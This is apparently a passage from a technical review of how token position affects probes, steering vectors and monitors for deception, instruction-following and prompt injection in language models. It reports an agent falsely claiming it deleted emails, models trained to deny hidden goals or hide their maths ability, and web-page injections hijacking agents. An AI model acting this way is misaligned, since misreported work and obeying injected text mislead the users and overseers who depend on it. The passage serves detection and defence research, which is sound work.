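Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: on the reply's last token, on the average of its tokens, and on all the tokens separately. They chose averaging, which transferred best between types of truth, such as facts, definitions and statements about fiction. The comparison somewhat favoured averaging, because they had already used averages to pick the candidate layers and they tested every probe on averages. The choice is sensible for their purpose, but it doesn't show that the last token lacks the signal.

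The data on sycophantic lies show why a probe that reads the reply may not be detecting something about the reply. In a deceptive example, the model answers A on its own but switches to D when the user, a supposed expert, says D. In the honest counterpart, the user says A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user both times, so agreement can't distinguish the two cases. But the user contradicts the model's own answer only in the deceptive case, and that difference is present before the reply starts. A probe at the last instruction token would show how much of the signal comes from the user's mistake.

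### One token or a whole turn

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes that read one token with probes that read every token of the last user message and the last reply. They trained both kinds on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained knowing falsehoods. In a typical test, an agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden one. After each step, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supply both "Yes." and "No." as answers. The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers.

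The whole-turn probes read the inserted question and its one-word answer, not the agent's whole history. All the probes use states that come after the suspicious action and can attend back to it, much like the states at an inserted assistant header. The comparison therefore shows whether a probe needs more than one token of this exchange.

On most of the larger models, the two single-token probes and the two whole-turn probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where both whole-turn probes scored 0.98, a linear probe on one token scored 0.89, and a small neural network on one token scored 0.94. The whole-turn probes also did consistently better than the single-token probes when a hint led a model to abandon its own answer to an exam question.

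The number of tokens may not be the only cause of these gaps, because the probes also differ in design. For Kimi K3, the linear probe has 43,014 parameters, and the two whole-turn probes have 5.5 and 8.1 million. The neural network on one token has 11 million and still did worse, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain its result. However, it handles each layer separately, and the researchers chose its training settings on another model, so they were not the best ones for Kimi K3. Training the same design on one token and then on the whole turn would isolate the effect of the number of tokens.

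*Telling FIBS* also provides the clearest case of deception without an instruction in the prompt. It studies models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, even when the transcripts have the same structure. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the models' states during lies from those during true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. An instruction in the prompt can't explain this result, but the probe might be detecting other traces of the models' different training.

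Results for the eight trained models ranged from 63% for one that hides its mathematical ability to 99.7% for one that promotes a fictional company. The probes did not clearly outperform the models' own tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to a follow-up question, which had a similar median AUROC. The researchers argue that the lowest-scoring model may not believe it has the goal in that context. If so, a probe for statements a model believes are false should not flag its denial.

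### Reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for deception in agents that use simulated email, shopping and payment services. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every email thread the user wanted gone. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions and labelled false claims as falsification.

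For monitoring, the researchers ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took a probe's highest score on any assistant token. The AUROC was 0.979 on 37 transcripts with falsification and 295 without. However, at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 false reports (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. With so few positive cases, a handful of transcripts can change these rates a lot.

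GLM only reads these transcripts, so the probe must be responding to properties of the text, such as a conflict between the report and earlier tool results, or merely a style common in false reports, rather than to deception by GLM itself. Zhang and colleagues did not compare token positions, so the low detection rate doesn't show that the assistant's tokens are the wrong ones to probe.

### Why position can matter little and a great deal

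These experiments all compare different things, so the 0.6% share for tokens does not necessarily conflict with the finding that disabling the template tokens can stop a model from lying.

| Study | Positions and comparison |
|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | the token before the answer, compared across layers and system prompts |
| Huan and colleagues | normal processing compared with disabled parts at the template tokens |
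| Natarajan and colleagues | training on different parts of the reply or on the template tokens |
| Ying and colleagues | training on the reply's last token, its average or all its tokens |
| Bajwa and Poesio | the reply's last token, its average or a learned weighting |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | the last token compared with the last user message and reply |
| Zhang and colleagues (*AgentDecept*) | no comparison; the highest score on the assistant's tokens |

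Natarajan and colleagues measured where a probe can learn to recognise the effects of an instruction, which reach many positions. Huan and colleagues measured where the model needs to compute to produce a particular lie. A probe can read a signal throughout the reply even if the model does the computation needed for the lie at a few tokens before the reply starts.

Whether a monitor runs on the prompt or the reply matters more for lies that the model doesn't plan in advance. If an agent decides 200 tokens into its reply to hide a failed tool call, a monitor on the prompt can detect only circumstances that make a lie more likely.

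How much position matters within the reply depends on how the evidence is spread. An instruction to deceive can affect every word, so the first five tokens may be about as useful for detecting deception as the whole reply. If the only evidence is a wrong number at the end of a stock sentence, it affects just the last few tokens, and averaging over the reply can hide it.

A direct test would be to train the same type of probe at the template tokens, the start of the reply and the answer, then apply all three probes to lies the model was not instructed to tell, such as denials of hidden goals. If the probe at the template tokens did as well as the one at the answer, the lie would probably have been determined before the model began to write.

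## Where the model tracks instructions and who gave them

Several of the deception probes seemed to respond to an instruction to deceive rather than to a lie. Instructions also matter for safety because a model has to determine which ones apply and who gave them. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains the line "Write the summary in German". A probe might detect any of three facts about that line.

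| What the probe may detect | In the example | Where researchers have looked for it |
|---|---|---|
| the content of the instruction | the summary should be in German | the end of the instruction; the last prompt token |
| whose instruction it is | the web page's, not the user's | every token of the text |
| whether the reply will comply | the summary will be in German | the last prompt token; the reply |

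The evidence on all three is thinner than the evidence on refusal. Some refusal studies patched one position after another. Instruction studies have mostly used probes to read one or two positions chosen in advance, and few test whether the model uses the information probed there.

### The content of an instruction

Early work looked at the end of the prompt. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compared states at the last input token for the same request with and without an instruction, such as a demand for JSON, a structured data format. The average difference, scaled to length one, gives a direction $u$. They then steered at every position in one layer:

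$$x' = x + (\bar{z} - x \cdot u)\,u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average value along $u$ in prompts that contain the instruction, so steering sets every state's value along $u$ to one typical of the last input token. On prompts without the instruction, steering raised the share of replies that met the format requirement from about 10% to about 30%. On prompts with the instruction, steering clearly helped only two of the four models.

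The vectors may partly represent the reply's first word. The JSON vector promoted tokens such as an opening bracket, and the vector for quotation marks promoted quotation marks. But the vector for replying in Urdu promoted "Pakistan" and "Islam", which are unlikely to begin a reply in Urdu, so it must also contain something broader about the instruction.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that a model summarises an instruction as soon as it has processed it. Their prompts gave the instruction first ("Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly") and the animal's name second. They copied the state at the instruction's final punctuation mark into a prompt that had only a filler token and the name. This moved the correct answer up the ranking of OLMo-2's predictions. The copied state can't depend on the animal, which comes later, so it must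 hold information about the task.

Copying the states from two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The measure may exaggerate this because it is the reciprocal of the answer's rank, so a rise from 100th to 10th place adds 0.09 and a rise from 10th to first adds 0.9. However, the same pattern appeared in the answer's raw score. Patching one layer at a time would therefore underestimate how much the model uses this position, as with the AND gates in the refusal example.

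An instruction's keywords matter mainly in the early layers. According to *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025), patching them in Llama models often changes the answer up to a certain layer, but rarely after it. By then, the information from the keywords has presumably reached later positions. Hu and colleagues saw a similar shift in refusal, where the signal moved from the harmful word to the tokens after it.

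### Whether the reply will comply

A model can represent an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would follow five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. They paired each type with the same 100 tasks and probed three token positions. Their "first token" is the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROCs on new tasks and, in the last column, on an instruction type left out of the training data.

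| Model | Last prompt token | Middle of the reply | End of the reply | Last prompt token, new instruction type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues suggest that, before they start writing, models may represent whether they will comply. The last column supports a simpler explanation, that the probes detect only the type of instruction. Some types are easier to follow than others, and Phi-3, which has the highest scores, followed every instruction of one type. A probe that detected only the type could do well on new tasks but would fail on new types, as these probes did. Steering along the probe's direction at the last prompt token raised success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The direction also aligned more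 closely with changes in a prompt's phrasing than with changes in the instruction's difficulty.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, reached the opposite conclusion, that models monitor compliance while writing and don't plan it beforehand. Their probes stayed near chance on the post-instruction tokens and reached 85% to 95% accuracy in the reply. But this pattern follows from how they built the data. They paired prompts with ready-made replies, and created the failures by swapping in replies that were correct for a different version of the instruction. For example, a request for five words might be paired with a 20-word sentence. Because of the causal mask, the model's states before the reply can't depend on it, so no probe on those tokens could have predicted the label. The accuracy in the reply shows that a model's states encode whether a text fits an instruction,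 but not that the model monitors its own writing, since it was reading replies supplied to it.

*LARFT* (2026) reports that a probe on the state at the first generated token can predict the length of the reply, mainly from around layer 10, and interprets this as planning. If the prompt asks for 500 words, however, the probe might only be detecting that number rather than a plan to follow the instruction. At the last generated token, a probe can recover the length of the text so far from layer 2 on, which looks more like a running count.

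Conflicting instructions make a better test, because the prompt contains both options and the probe must predict which one the model follows. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system message and a user message with incompatible demands, such as JSON and plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. At the last prompt token, a probe predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the kind of conflict, the style of each message and which side made which demand reached 0.80, so the model's state added 17 percentage points. Most of the probe's success is therefore not evidence of an internal decision.

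Even the extra 17 points don't show that the model represents the system message's authority. Some of the conflicts concern the reply's first word, such as whether to start with "Hello" or "Greetings", and the state at the last prompt token has to predict that word anyway.

On four of the conflicts, steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Steering with the average of four directions, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Steering of this kind may also make a model follow instructions more regardless of who gave them. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found this effect with vectors built from social cues such as authority and consensus.

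### Who is speaking

The role markers in the chat template are supposed to identify the source of each message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how much these markers influence behaviour. They kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied their order, their chat role and a written label such as "Operator policy for this deployment". They tested 14 open models, most of them both with and without reasoning.

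When two conflicting lines shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed one of them obeyed the first. When each line had its own message, the share was only 23% to 63%. A few template tokens between the lines can therefore change which instruction prevails, although separating the lines also moved them out of the message that contained the task. The system role itself gave little protection. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file to write to, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation prevailed less often as a real system message than as a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all the models.

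These results concern only behaviour, so a model might identify the source of an instruction correctly but give it the wrong priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for a representation of the source in the model's internal states. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a probe to predict the role at each token. Since the text was the same, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the markers' effects on those states.

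They then applied the probe to the model's reasoning tokens in a conversation in GPT-OSS 20B. With the correct markers, the probe gave these tokens an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In four models, text written in the style of a user but placed inside tool markers still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output. The score for the system role, by contrast, fell steadily with distance from the start of the prompt, and inserting system markers further along did not raise it.

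Ye and colleagues present evidence that style and markers move a model's internal state along the same direction, and that style usually has the larger effect. They conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal states, but this goes further than their evidence, because the true marker might still be readable along another direction. Training a probe on text whose style and markers conflict could test this, but their training data included no such text.

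The role scores predict behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected command scored lowest as user text to 70% when it scored highest. The command was always the same, so its content can't explain the difference, but the text around it varied and could have affected compliance in some other way.

Here the signal is mainly in the tokens of the text itself rather than in the template. It concerns who wrote the text the model is reading, whereas the persona features at the turn boundary concern the character the model is about to reply as.

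### Instructions inside documents

A monitor can sometimes detect an instruction from the wrong source without relying on the model to represent the source. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared the last token's state before and after a model read a document:

$$\Delta = x_{\text{last}}(\text{user's task} + \text{document}) - x_{\text{last}}(\text{user's task})$$

The researchers called a change in the model's apparent task "task drift". Any new instruction that shows up in $\Delta$ must have come from the document. They also ended both inputs with a sentence asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, so the last token was always the same, as with an inserted assistant header. They found that this sentence might not be necessary.

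Linear probes on $\Delta$ reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in the best layers of all six models. When the researchers fed in documents word by word, a related measure of drift rose at the start of the injected instruction and kept rising as the model processed more of it. This drift was about the same whether or not the model later followed the instruction, so it indicates that the model has detected an instruction but doesn't predict whether it will comply.

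In one test on Phi-3, the harmless documents contained the same questions as the injected instructions, but as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering..."). The AUROC for separating the two was 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23, so the later layers evidently distinguish a request to the model from a question the text merely mentions.

Later work shows how much such scores depend on which moments are compared. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes at the last token before an agent's next action. The usual test compares moments just after an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only how far the conversation had progressed and how long its texts were scored 0.91 to 0.98 on this test, without using the model's states.

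They then compared each attack with the same point in a conversation without the injection. In applications included in the training data, the standard probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, these probes flagged 80% of the injection-free cases and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data and slightly changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11% and raised the AUROC to 0.98. The token position stayed the same, so the improvement came mostly from better training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probe detected only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard one detected 95%.

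*CachePrune* (2026) describes a defence that removes activity linked to instruction-following from the keys and values that a model stores while it reads a document. With this defence, injected instructions succeeded much less often, and the model still followed the user's instructions. This is causal evidence that the model uses the states at the document's token positions, but it doesn't show whether the edit changes the injected instruction's apparent source or simply weakens its content.

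### When a neutral instruction weakens refusal

If a position holds information about both harm and instructions, a probe for one may respond to the other. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, presented at ICML in 2026, suggests that this is a practical problem. It shows that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request can make models of various types and sizes refuse less often. In Qwen3 1.7B, the directions computed for refusal, harm and instructions partly overlapped in the information they contained about harm and instructions.

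As an invented example of such an overlap, suppose harm shifts a state by (2, 0) and a neutral instruction shifts it by (−1.2, 1). A probe trained on requests without extra instructions uses only the first number and classifies a request as harmful if that number is above 1. It would miss a harmful request with the neutral instruction, because the first number would be 0.8. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests, with and without the instruction, can learn to add 1.2 times the second number, which cancels the instruction's effect on the score.

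| Request | State | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| harmless, with neutral instruction | (−1.2, 1) | −1.2 | 0 |
| harmful, with neutral instruction | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 2 |

The first probe misses the harmful request when it comes with an instruction, even though the model represents the harm as strongly as it does without the instruction. The second probe works because adding an instruction and reducing the harm shift the model's activations in partly different directions. If both shifts lay along the same line, no linear probe could distinguish them.

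Neutral instructions can also change which positions researchers read. If "Answer in two sentences." follows "How do I make a bomb?", the last instruction token becomes the full stop, several tokens after the question mark. A harmfulness probe at that position would read a state that follows harmless text, so a weaker score might reflect distance from the harmful word rather than interference between two signals. Placing the neutral instruction before the request would separate the two explanations.

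The steering results suggest that a neutral instruction changes more than the strength of the refusal signal. In Qwen3 1.7B, a vector computed from prompts without instructions was not enough to restore refusal once a neutral instruction was present, but vectors related to instructions and not to refusal did restore it. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found may therefore control refusal less reliably in prompts that contain other instructions, as most real system messages do. The instruction-related vectors might have worked by reducing the model's attention to the neutral instruction, in which case we would learn little from them about how the model represents harm.

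## How the choice of position changes steering results

Every steering experiment involves two choices of position: where the vector comes from and where it goes. A researcher computes a vector $r_p$ at the extraction position $p$, then adds it with strength $\alpha$ at a set $S$ of application positions:

$$x_i' = x_i + \alpha\, r_p \qquad \text{for every } i \in S$$

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from a single token position and intervened at all positions. The choice of where to extract a direction and the choice of where to intervene can each make a concept look steerable when it isn't, or hide an effect that a different position would have shown.

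### A vector for the letter of the answer

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for social judgments change the judgment or only the letter of the answer. Their main data came from NormBank, a collection of social norms in which a behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The prompt gives the scenario, then a question, three lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers computed each vector from states at the end of this prompt, subtracting the mean state for one judgment from the mean state for another, such as taboo from expected.

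At that position the model is about to write C for "expected" and A for "taboo", so the difference may reflect the judgment, the letter or both. To separate them, the researchers kept the vector and changed what the letters stood for:

| Letter | During extraction | In one relabelled test |
|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | expected |
| B | normal | taboo |
| C | expected | normal |

When the letters are reassigned so that A means "expected" and B means "taboo", a vector for the judgment "expected" should favour A, and a vector for the letter C should still favour C. Suppose a vector raises the score of C by 2, lowers that of A by 1 and leaves B unchanged. With the original letters, where C meant "expected" and A meant "taboo", the vector raises "expected" by 3 relative to "taboo", and the steering looks successful. With the new letters, the same vector lowers "expected" by 1 relative to "taboo".

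The real vectors behaved much like this one. With the original letters, they raised the target judgment's log-probability relative to the alternative by an average of 4.63 across four models and three pairs of judgments, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the relabelling in the table, the target judgment's relative log-probability fell by 0.33, while that of the letter that originally stood for it rose by 3.00. In the other four relabellings, the effect on the letters was also larger than the effect on the judgments.

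The researchers then took the vector from the end of the scenario text, before the question and the options, but still added it just before the answer. The table gives averages over the five relabellings. The first two columns show the change in the gap between two options' probabilities, and the overall shift measures how far all three options' probabilities moved.

| Source of the vector | Effect on the letter | Effect on the judgment | Overall shift |
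|---|---|---|---|
| just before the answer | 0.2181 | 0.0170 | 0.1124 |
| end of the scenario | 0.0037 | 0.0068 | 0.0095 |
| end of the scenario, rescaled to the first vector's length | 0.0085 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

Extracting the vector earlier, at the end of the scenario, cut the effect on the letter by 98.3% and the overall shift by 91.5%. The drop in the letter effect is expected, because the causal mask keeps the state at that position from containing any information about the options that follow. The drop in the overall shift shows that the earlier vector hardly changed the answers, and its effect on the judgment was smaller too. Moving the extraction position therefore avoided the confound but didn't produce a usable vector for the judgment. Matching the vectors' lengths didn't help, and neither did adding the earlier vector at the end of the scenario. The states there may still represent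 the judgment in a form that this kind of steering doesn't use.

The confound does not appear in every case. Qwen2.5 7B followed the judgment more than the letter when Gao, Peng and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols. On Social Chemistry 101, a second collection of norms, the vectors followed the judgment on average in all five relabellings, but the researchers used different layers and strengths there. They used no chat template in these tests, so the position just before the answer has the same role as the last prompt token but is not a template token.

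Researchers tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector had a large effect on answers to two-option questions but did not increase refusals in open-ended replies. Reporting only the two-option result would overstate what the vector controls.

### States just before the behaviour

The end of the prompt can still be a good place to extract a vector. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only the source of the vector and always added it while the model wrote its reply. They steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, using many emojis or refusing. The table gives the average share of replies that showed the target and remained readable, at the best layers and strength for each source.

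| Text the vector comes from | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| prompt with an instruction to show the target | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| the same prompt with an answer that shows it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best steering vectors came from the state just before the reply, after the model had read the instruction but before it acted on it. Text that already showed the behaviour was a poor source of steering vectors on its own. Ye, Ran and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

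This fits the result on answer letters. In a multiple-choice test, the model is about to write a letter, so a vector from that position will contain the letter. The steering success here can't have the same explanation, because the models were answering open-ended questions.

The state before the reply also contains the question and the chat format. To remove these, the researchers subtracted the state produced by a matching prompt with the same final question and reply opening but no instruction or examples for the target. Compared with the usual subtraction of negative examples, this raised the average success rate from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen2.5 7B. The same subtraction would not remove the letter from a NormBank vector, because there the letter changes with the judgment. Averaging vectors from all six assignments of letters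 to judgments should cancel the letter's contribution.

### Choosing the token by attention

Whether a concept seems steerable can depend even on which token of the assistant header the steering vector comes from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for its thoughts on general statements, and half of the prompts began with a prefix that activates the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four header tokens. The researchers extracted vectors at each of these tokens and measured the share of concepts that each token's vectors could steer.

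| Extraction token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Academic experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| header-opening marker (24) | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| role word (25) | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| header-closing marker (26) | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| line break (27) | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
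| chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Vectors extracted one token before the role word could steer three-quarters of the fears, while vectors from the role word itself failed for most of them. A failure at one extraction position is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for a concept.

The last row comes from a rule that picks a token separately in each layer. With 32 layers and four tokens there are $4^{32}$ combinations, far too many to test. The rule instead assumes that the concept is most active at the token that attends most to the prefix:

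$$t_l = \arg\max_{t} \; \max_{p} \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^{(l)}_{tj}(p)$$

For each header token $t$, it sums the token's attention to the prefix in layer $l$ and takes the highest sum over all prompts $p$ with the prefix. It then selects the token with the highest result. If the header-opening marker reaches 0.30 in layer 10 and the other three tokens stay below 0.15, the vector for layer 10 comes from the marker.

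The attention rule raised the share of steerable concepts from 49.3% to 78.2%. The lower figure is for the header-closing marker, which an earlier study with the same concepts had used throughout. The best single token reached 61.3%, and using the best token for each class of concept would have averaged 73.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from matching the token to the class, and only the academic experts clearly benefited beyond that. However, the attention rule avoids the steering tests of all four tokens that are needed to find the best one for each class.

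Attention weights don't reliably show what a head passes on, so the evidence for the rule is its steering success. The rule also did better than picking the token whose state changed most when the prefix was present. Davarmanesh and colleagues added the vectors at every position, so their results concern only where to extract them.

The best extraction position also varies between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found the best refusal vector at position −1 in Gemma 2 2B, −4 in Llama 3.2 3B and −8 in Qwen3 8B. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that templates differ in length, which can change the best position. The same position number can also refer to different tokens in different templates.

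### Equal strengths are not equal doses

The positions where a steering vector is added limit how strong the steering can be. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took all their vectors from the last prompt token and added them at four sets of positions. For each set, their maximum was the smallest strength at which most replies started to become incoherent.

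| Application positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| all prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| all output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| all tokens | 3 | 3 |

The choice of strength can change which positions seem to matter. Suppose a researcher compares the first two rows in Gemma. At a strength of 5, steering all prompt tokens is at its limit, while steering the last prompt token is at a tenth of its limit and may have no visible effect. The researcher might conclude that the last prompt token doesn't matter. At a strength of 50, steering all prompt tokens would produce gibberish, and steering would seem to work only at the last prompt token.

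Multiplying the strength by the number of positions doesn't give a usable measure of dose either. The replies had up to 32 tokens, so steering all output tokens can add the vector up to 32 times as often as steering the last prompt token, yet the two limits are the same. The limits are round numbers and probably rough, but a 32-fold difference would still be visible.

Part of the answer is that a later position receives the vector through attention, in proportion to the weight it gives each steered position. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derived the strength $\beta$ at a single position $j$ that matches a strength of $\lambda$ at every position in a set $S$ that includes $j$:

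$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ before steering. If a head gives the whole prompt 60% of its weight and the last prompt token 6%, steering every prompt token at strength 5 corresponds to steering only the last one at strength $5 \times 0.60 / 0.06 = 50$. A token that gets little attention would need a much higher strength to have the same influence on later positions.

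The match holds for one head at one later position, and it is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Attention weights differ between heads, so no single strength makes two sets of positions equivalent throughout the model. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by the formula still came closest, among those tried, to reproducing the attention output from steering 128 positions. Zhu and Zhu warn that matching the attention output doesn't identify the best strength for controlling behaviour.

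The dose also depends on the vector's length. A strength of 2 with a vector of length 10 makes the same change as a strength of 1 with a vector of length 20. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at whatever length the subtraction produces, so its strengths can't be compared with those for vectors scaled to length one.

Some methods deliberately vary the steering strength from token to token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a method that pushes a state in proportion to how far it falls short of a threshold and leaves states above the threshold alone. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a separate strength for each token to imitate the effect of a written instruction. For these methods, a list of the steered positions doesn't show how strongly each one was steered.

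### Steering a single token

When researchers choose the steering strength separately for each set of positions, steering a single token can produce much of the effect. Zhu and Zhu steered one token, five tokens or the whole reply, always starting at the last prompt token. In one comparison on OLMo 3 7B, they picked the strength for each number of tokens that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's score on a general knowledge test.

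Across four models and five tasks, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token and reduced accuracy less, though steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. A vector that works when added everywhere may therefore be needed at only a few positions, and adding it at the others may mostly reduce accuracy.

When steering at the last prompt token works, there are two possible explanations. The steered state may keep influencing the reply through attention, or it may change only the first word, and the model then continues from there. In one example, a model steered only at the last prompt token began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could test the second by starting the unsteered model's reply with "Sorry". If it refused just as often, the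 first word would be enough to explain the result.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) presents a method that steers a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and none in the reply. It attributes the effect mainly to the first mechanism, changes in the keys and values that the model stores for those tokens and reads while generating the reply.

### How a refusal vector acts through attention

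A steering vector can affect attention by changing which positions the heads attend to or what information they take from those positions. Cheng and colleagues measured both effects for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They added the vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones.

To test the first route, at each step they ran the model without steering, saved all the attention weights, and forced the steered model to use them. To test the second, they did the same with the value vectors. They also removed the steering vector's direct contribution to the values or to the MLPs, leaving its indirect effects in place.

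| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| changes in attention weights | 8.83% |
| changes in value vectors | 64.00% |
| the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00% |
| the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.17% |

Refusal steering thus works mainly by adding the vector to the values that attention heads read from the steered positions. The heads carry it onwards with nearly the same attention weights as before, which is roughly the condition under which the formula for matching strengths is exact. The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap.

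The small effect of the attention weights may partly result from the choice of application positions. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every prompt and output token. If this shifts the query by $\delta_q$ and every key by $\delta_k$, the match between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(q_i + \delta_q) \cdot (k_j + \delta_k) = q_i \cdot k_j + \delta_q \cdot k_j + (q_i + \delta_q) \cdot \delta_k$$

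The last term is the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels it. Normalisation and the encoding of word order make the cancellation inexact in a real model, but much of the vector's effect on the keys should disappear when the vector is added at every position. If the researcher steers only position 27, the last term applies to that position alone and can change how much attention it gets. The 8.83% may therefore be too low for single-token steering, and repeating the experiment with the vector at only one position would test this.

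The same study also compared three refusal vectors obtained by different methods but applied at the same layer. Their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections through which they acted overlapped by about 90% or more. A low cosine similarity between vectors from different positions therefore does not necessarily mean that they work through different parts of the model.

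### What a steering paper needs to report

A claim such as "refusal is at position 27" requires more than a successful steering result. The paper should report at least the following:

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| the template, and the token at the extraction position | "position −4" may be a different token in another model |
| results from other extraction positions, with the application positions fixed | a concept may look unsteerable because the vector came from the wrong token |
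| the application positions, including whether the vector stays on during the reply | an effect of the whole sequence may look like an effect of one position |
| the layer, the vector's length, and how the researchers chose the strength for each set of positions | a difference in dose may look like a difference between positions |
| how coherent and accurate the replies remain | damage to the model may look like control |
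| results with random vectors of the same length | any large disturbance might have the same effect |
| results with changed answer labels or open-ended replies | a vector for a letter or a first word may look like a vector for a judgment |

The most useful addition would be an experiment that crosses the two choices by taking vectors from positions 22 and 27 and adding each at both positions, which gives four combinations. If both vectors work only when added at position 27, the difference lies in where the model is sensitive to steering. If only the vector from position 22 works, wherever it is added, the difference lies in what the two states contain. Gao, Peng and colleagues report three of the four combinations for their two positions. They don't report taking the vector from just before the answer and adding it at the end of the scenario.

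Even all four combinations would not show that the model normally uses the state at position 27, which requires patching.

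## How the choice of position changes probes and monitors

A monitor can be useful even if the model never uses the states the monitor reads, so justifying a monitor takes less causal evidence than showing where the model makes a decision. But a monitor has to meet requirements that a laboratory probe does not.

### What a deployed monitor has to do

A laboratory probe usually gives one score to a short, finished text. A deployed monitor scores conversations that are still in progress, some hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and may have to intervene before it is clear how they will develop. Nearly all of these conversations are harmless, so the developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the monitor's threshold to meet it.

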